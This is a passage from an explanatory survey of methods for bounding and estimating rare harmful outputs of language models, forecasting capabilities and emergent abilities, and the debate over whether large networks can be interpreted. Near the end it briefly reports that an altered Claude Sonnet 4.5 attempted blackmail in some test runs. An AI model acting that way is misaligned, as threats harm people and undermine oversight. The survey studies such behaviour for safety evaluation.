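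Subtracting the model's average activations on 64 harmless responses to the prompt from its average activations on 64 harmful ones gives a direction associated with harm. The search prioritizes likely branches whose activations point in this direction. If the direction is misleading, the search may find little, but the bound remains sound because it counts only text that the oracle has flagged.

In one test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and the oracle flagged any response that named one of three chemicals. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no flagged response and gave a 95% interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. With the same budget, the search proved a lower bound of 4 in 10 million. The upper figure is over 100,000 times the lower one, and the true value could be anywhere between them. On a similar prompt,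 the best lower bound for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 3 in 100 trillion. A flagged response is therefore possible, but it might never occur in practice.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, giving both a similar budget. On the toxicity task with Gemma 3 12B, their version proved 20 prompts risky and BEAVER proved 47. With a small Qwen model, the counts were 6 and 8. Their version can never prove a prompt safe, because it gives no upper bound on the probability of harm. The comparison used the 10% threshold, but Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for probabilities far below that.

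Neither method's bounds apply to any other prompt. Changing one word of the prompt creates a new tree, and verifiers that cover a whole set of inputs can't yet handle models this large. The bounds also depend on the oracle, which raises the same problem as specifying a harmful output for a verifier. In the toxicity task, a response counted as toxic if the Detoxify classifier scored it, or any prefix of it, at 0.5 or higher, so an insult that Detoxify misses counts as allowed. No program can decide in general whether code is secure, so the code oracle checks for known insecure patterns.

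### Failures that are rare over inputs

A model that always outputs its most likely token gives only one response to each prompt, but the prompts that cause a failure may be rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton, working at ARC, studied how often a random input would make a transformer with one, two or four layers choose a particular next token. They used eight input distributions, which produced text such as hexadecimal strings and jumbled English words, and drew each token independently.

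The reference values came from running each model on 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. The target tokens were then chosen from those with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target even once.

One family of methods uses *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the target is more common and then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$ and $r(x)$ is its new probability, then

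$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{target}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}\left[\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{target}]\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\text{target}]$ is 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise. Suppose the target appears only when three input tokens each take one particular value, and each value has a probability of 1/100. The target's probability is one in a million. If we raise each of those probabilities to 1/2, the target appears in one run out of eight. Each appearance gets a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^3=8\times10^{-6}$, and $8\times10^{-6}/8$ is again one in a million.

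The difficulty is finding a good new distribution. One of Wu and Hilton's methods adjusts the probabilities at each position separately, using gradients to estimate how much each token would raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs where the target's logit is high. It can therefore find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

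Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, as long as the new distribution doesn't exclude any input that produces the target. But an individual estimate can be badly wrong, and it is zero if the search never finds such an input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen output. Importance sampling would fail on this model, although treating the output as random would give a good estimate of the probability.

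### Extrapolating from activations

The other family of methods doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. *Quadratic logit decomposition* runs the model on $n$ ordinary inputs and records the vector just before the unembedding matrix. It rescales these vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, then splits each one into two parts. Part $a$ lies along a direction chosen for its influence on the target, and part $b$ is the rest. The method combines every $a$ with every $b$ and calculates the share of the $n^2$ combinations that would make the model output the target:

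$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j): a^{(i)}+b^{(j)}\ \text{gives the target}\}.$$

With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. A sorting method counts the successful combinations without checking each one. In the best case, where both parts contribute equally to the target, an event with a probability of $10^{-8}$ requires about 10,000 runs instead of 100 million. If only one part matters, the method has no advantage over sampling.

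The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, but the rescaling ensures only that they are uncorrelated. For example, let $a$ be a standard normal number and let $b=a^2-1$. They are uncorrelated, although $a$ determines $b$. Whenever $a$ is above 3, $b$ is above 8, so $a$ can never be above 3 while $b$ is negative. Treating them as independent would give that combination a probability of about one in 1,100. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more runs, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption was the main problem.

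They scored each estimate $\hat p$ against the reference probability $p$ using

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

A perfect estimate scores 0. Overestimating by a factor of ten scores 1.40, and underestimating by the same factor scores 6.70. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the logits | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
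| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk had a clear advantage on the largest model. But a score of 1.48 is still about what an estimator would get if it overestimated every probability by a factor of 11.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it might offer a new way to make failures rarer. A developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which developers already do. Extrapolation could work even when nobody can find such an input. It is also a step towards ARC's estimates that require no forward pass, although it still needs sampled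 activations.

### When the estimate is zero

The scoring formula divides by the estimate, so an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton avoided this by first adjusting each method's estimates with a fitted curve. But fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a score that stays finite:

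$$\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number that keeps the penalty finite when $\hat p=0$. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. When $\alpha$ is about 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor receive about the same penalty, and higher values penalise underestimates more. Setting $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0$ gives the older formula.

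Parulekar and Liu also introduce an estimator based on *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$ of some score $s$,

$$\Pr[s\ge L_K]=\Pr[s\ge L_1]\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr[s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}].$$

If each of six steps has a probability of 1/10, the whole event has a probability of one in a million. An idealised version might start with 1,000 random points and keep the 100 with the highest scores. It would copy these until there were 1,000 again, then move the copies at random, rejecting any move that would take a copy below the new level. Repeating this six times reaches the rare event without having to find a one-in-a-million point in a single draw.

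In Parulekar and Liu's method, the points are activation vectors near the end of the transformer. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit once the score reaches zero. The random moves follow a probability distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how good the fit is. A vector the method reaches may not correspond to any input. The fitted distribution still assumes that the rescaled coordinates are independent, although a user can replace it with a better distribution.

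The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates. When it penalized both about equally, multilevel splitting did better than every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better than multilevel splitting because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets.

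Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate, while someone with limited time to investigate false alarms might prefer the less biased one. But a tendency to overestimate doesn't provide an upper bound, since the method can still underestimate the probability of a particular token.

The reference values are uncertain too. A token that appeared four times in 4.3 billion runs has a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from about 0.25 to 2.4 in a billion. Parulekar and Liu found that the advantage of multilevel splitting was concentrated among rare targets, and the rarest of these have the least reliable reference values. All these experiments used small transformers, artificial inputs and single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could filter out one dangerous token, and the more worrying behaviours involve long outputs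 or actions in the world.

### Proofs, confidence statements and estimates

| Method | Kind of result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson interval | Confidence statement | Independent runs on inputs like future ones |
| BEAVER | Proof of upper and lower bounds | One prompt, a fixed oracle and a maximum length |
| Search by Nazeri and colleagues | Proof of a lower bound on harm | One prompt and an oracle for which harmful text stays harmful |
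| Importance sampling | Estimate that is right on average | Finding inputs that produce the target |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Estimate without a guarantee | Independence of the two parts |
| Multilevel splitting on activations | Estimate without a guarantee | The fitted distribution of activations |

Proofs about individual prompts can also support a statistical claim about a larger set of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts for each task at random from a larger set, counted those BEAVER had proved risky, and calculated a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts in that set. For every model, they could say with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the email prompts in the larger set were risky. They counted prompts that BEAVER couldn't resolve as not risky, so the true share may be higher than the interval's upper end.

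The larger set contains 10,000 email prompts, made by combining 50 requests with variations on one set of instructions. It doesn't represent what users will type. BEAVER took an average of 0.4 seconds per email prompt when it processed many at once, so it could check all 10,000 for one model in a little over an hour. That would replace the confidence statement with a proof, but only for those prompts.

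## Predicting abilities before training, and the argument that large networks are irreducibly complex

Counting a model's failures requires a model that already exists. Developers would also like to know what a model will do before they pay to train it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind that worked. The company predicted GPT-4's final loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. It used the formula

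$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c.$$

Here $C$ is the compute used for training, $b$ is negative, and $c$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. OpenAI fitted $a$, $b$ and $c$ to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using partial results, and tested it on company code that was not in the training data. OpenAI calls the prediction highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

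For example, suppose $c=1$ and a hundredfold increase in compute halves the rest of the loss. If a small model has a loss of 2, one with 10,000 times as much compute should have a loss of $1+1/4=1.25$. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens would then be about 29%. We can make this forecast without any weights or knowledge of how the model works, but we can't tell from it which tokens the model will predict well.

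OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute:

$$-\mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right]=\alpha\,C^{-k}.$$

The average runs over a set of problems $P$. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The formula can't handle a problem that the small models never solve, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. It also predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate, which doesn't determine the average pass rate. Pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems give the same average logarithm as 30% on both, but the average pass rate is 50% in the first case and 30% in the second.

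### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that the larger ones would fail too.

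People have misjudged such failures before. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. A later model, PaLM, succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the major changes they had proposed.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. Suppose a model with $N$ parameters gets each token right with probability

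$$p=\exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),\qquad\alpha<0.$$

The probability $p$ that a model gets a single token right rises smoothly with its size $N$. If an answer counts only when all $L$ of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, the score is $p^L$. The table shows this score for five-digit answers, assuming the loss halves with each tenfold increase in size.

| Relative size | Loss per digit | Answers entirely right | Wrong digits out of five |
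|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 61% | 0.5 |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would very probably score zero and seem to lack the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by the number of wrong digits and found steady improvement with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the original measure. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

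Using a continuous score does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that, on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, the probability of the correct answer began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold.

Chance in training also matters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained to add that differ only in their random seed. Their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds something similar in Pythia models trained with ten seeds per size. At the smaller sizes, some models learned to continue a repeated sequence and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten learned it. Someone who trained one model of each size might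 see a sudden jump, but the size at which it appeared would depend partly on chance.

All-or-nothing scores can still be the ones that matter, because a sum with one wrong digit is usually useless. A developer can forecast a smoother quantity and convert it to an all-or-nothing score with the formula $p^L$, but the accuracy of the conversion depends on how close the errors are to independent.

### How well task forecasts work

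In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to pretraining loss. Only 18 (39%) followed a smooth, predictable trend. On the others, performance fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

The setup can also change the result. On a test of common-sense questions, one research group found that scores rose and fell as scale increased, while another found a clean trend. The loss also depends on the text used to measure it. For a question-answering task, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which training data seemed better. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and think better techniques might overcome the problem.

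Forecasts become more reliable when less changes between models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities if they were pretrained on the same data, even when their sizes, architectures and tokenizers differ. Developers usually train a new generation of models on new data, so they may not be able to rely on this.

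*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a network trained to predict a model's future scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. Its error on a single task could still be large, and the method needs a training run that has already produced some scores.

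Knowing the mechanism behind an ability can also help predict when a model will learn it. Haiku's completion of "Aunt Sally" is an example of induction, an ability that relies on an attention head that records which token came before each position. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The time when this head formed predicted when each model would learn induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of training. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

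Howe's forecast intervals contained the right time in all 15 held-out runs. The Clopper-Pearson method gives 95% confidence that they would do so in at least 82% of similar runs. Howe's forecasting method requires knowing the precursor in advance, and nobody has a list of precursors for the abilities that worry developers most.

Some abilities also depend on how people use a model after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped when people prompted models to work step by step. It reports that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

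### Computational irreducibility

There are several arguments that the difficulty is permanent. In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting its outcome takes almost as many steps as the process itself. His examples are cellular automata, in which a fixed rule repeatedly recolours a row of cells.

Suppose each cell in a row turns black whenever exactly one of its two neighbours was black on the previous step, and the pattern starts with one black cell. After $t$ steps, ignoring the alternate cells that are always white, cell $k$ is black exactly when the binomial coefficient $\binom tk$ is odd. The coefficient is odd exactly when $t$, written in binary, has a 1 everywhere $k$ does. The colour of a cell in the millionth row can therefore be found by comparing 20 binary digits instead of simulating a million steps.

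Under another rule, rule 30, a cell's new colour also depends on its own current colour. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for finding the centre cell's colour after a million steps. But over many steps the centre cell is black about half the time, so anyone can estimate its average colour without knowing its colour at a particular step.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram applies the idea to networks. He argues that simple rules commonly produce irreducible behaviour, and that training selects whatever complicated computation happens to give the right results, without building an orderly mechanism. He concludes that we can expect "limited pockets of computational reducibility" but no general account of what a trained system does.

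His evidence comes from grids in which each cell follows one of two rules. A program changes one cell's rule at random and keeps the change if the result gets no worse. In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. A simple solution is easy to design by hand, but the random search usually found complicated ones with no recognisable plan.

The 432-parameter network is consistent with this view so far, but other trained networks aren't. The network that does modular addition approximates an integral, and the network that finds the largest of four numbers follows a rule that can be stated in one sentence. Wolfram's second premise therefore seems too strong as a claim about training in general, and nobody has shown that it holds for a language model. General claims about programs, including Rice's theorem, don't settle what is true of a particular network.

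Even if a language model were irreducible, this would limit only some predictions. A forward pass gives its next-token probabilities for one known prompt. Questions about many prompts at once are harder, but they can have shortcuts even if the individual runs do not. Cumulant propagation estimates averages in some wide random networks with less compute than sampling, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average loss before the model was finished. Rare failures are harder to predict, because an accurate average may give almost no information about them.

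### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a short explanation of a whole large model is unlikely to exist. They say that a large model's abilities take up terabytes of weights, while a person can only work with a short explanation, perhaps a paragraph or a kilobyte. If a kilobyte could capture the model's behaviour, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A compressed account would lose the edge cases, where many of the risks lie.

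The counting behind this is sound. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so it can distinguish at most $2^{8000}$ models, and a terabyte at most $2^{8\times10^{12}}$. Some of the information in the weights has no effect on behaviour, and developers can often store weights less precisely without much harm. But reducing each weight from 16 bits to 4 would still leave 250 gigabytes, or 250 million kilobytes.

The argument is much weaker against explanations of particular behaviours. A list of a million random ten-digit numbers has no short full description, but "every entry has ten digits" is short and true. Checking that statement means reading the entire list, which a computer can do. ARC's proposed explanations may likewise be as long as the weights, because only an algorithm has to use them.

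A network can also be much larger than its task requires. The rule "attend more to larger numbers and copy what is attended to" describes most of what an 8,320-weight transformer does, but it doesn't identify the roughly 0.08% of sequences that the model gets wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases therefore applies even to this model, and it should matter more for tasks that nobody knew how to program. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

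Past work gives Hendrycks and Hiscott some support. They cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, researchers found components involved in one task, but these did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In another study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tested it on a different collection of sentences.

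Large models may still be predictable. Hendrycks and Hiscott object only to starting from the smallest parts, and they compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule.

### Small differences in generated text

According to the feedback argument, nobody can predict a model's long outputs, because the model reads its own output and a small difference in wording or rounding can change everything that follows.

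The premises are reasonable. In Ladner and Althoff's tests, a single synonym was sometimes enough to change GPT-2's next token, and much smaller effects add up over a long reply. If a disturbance has a chance $q$ of changing each token, the probability that $n$ tokens stay the same is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

With $q=0.001$, a 500-token reply has a 61% chance of staying the same, and a 5,000-token reply has a chance of less than 1%.

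This formula gives only the chance that the wording changes. Two replies can share no sentence and still give the same answer, as with the refusals that BEAVER couldn't resolve. Similarly, the unaltered Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in its test scenario, although the wording could differ between runs.

A model's actions can also differ between runs of the same prompt. The altered version of Sonnet attempted blackmail in some runs but not in most. No one could have predicted which runs from the prompt alone, but repeated runs can estimate the rate. Prediction is harder when a model acts over many steps, because an early choice also changes the files, websites or people it deals with later. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that explaining the network may not be enough to explain a system built around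 it, especially one that runs the model in a loop.

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state the assumption that interpretability research depends on, which they call the *principle of explanatory optimism*. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain kinds of intelligence. The weak version is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both versions allow people to use notes, tools and as much time as they need, so they are not limited to a kilobyte.

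The principle would be false if a model relied on a large set of "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into terms a person understands. Concepts that are merely unfamiliar don't count, since people can learn new ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and give no argument that it is true. They also leave open which intelligences it covers and how to measure "most". They suggest variance explained as one possible measure, but the J-space experiments on Sonnet 4.5 give a reason to distrust that measure.

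Biology gives a good reason to take the weak version seriously. Nobody can derive a person's life from their genome, but biologists can explain sickle-cell disease. One changed letter in a gene alters one amino acid in haemoglobin, which makes the protein clump together and deform red blood cells. Doctors can use that explanation to predict who will have the disease and to find a target for treatment. Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku has had a similar partial success. Replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento.

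Partial knowledge in biology has limits that are also relevant to language models. Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail, often despite a plausible explanation of how they should work, so regulators require trials as well as explanations.

### Complete or pragmatic aims

Researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Google DeepMind's team turned away from sparse autoencoders in March 2025. A month later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott responded in May that the returns from such work had been "roughly nonexistent" and that funders should scale it down.

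DeepMind's decision is evidence against one tool on the tasks its team tried. Hendrycks and Hiscott's verdict looks too harsh, given the interventions that have worked on Haiku and Sonnet. But neither DeepMind's decision nor those interventions show whether a complete account is achievable.

Part of the disagreement is about what the explanations are for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi repeat a saying from the field that a network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing its behaviour requires a much more precise one. An account at the finest scale would also include a lot of noise.

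Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. This can change a model's behaviour without anyone tracing a circuit. But their argument about edge cases also applies to this method. A single direction for honesty is a very short description of when a model tells the truth, so it could fail on the same unusual prompts that a simplified circuit leaves out.
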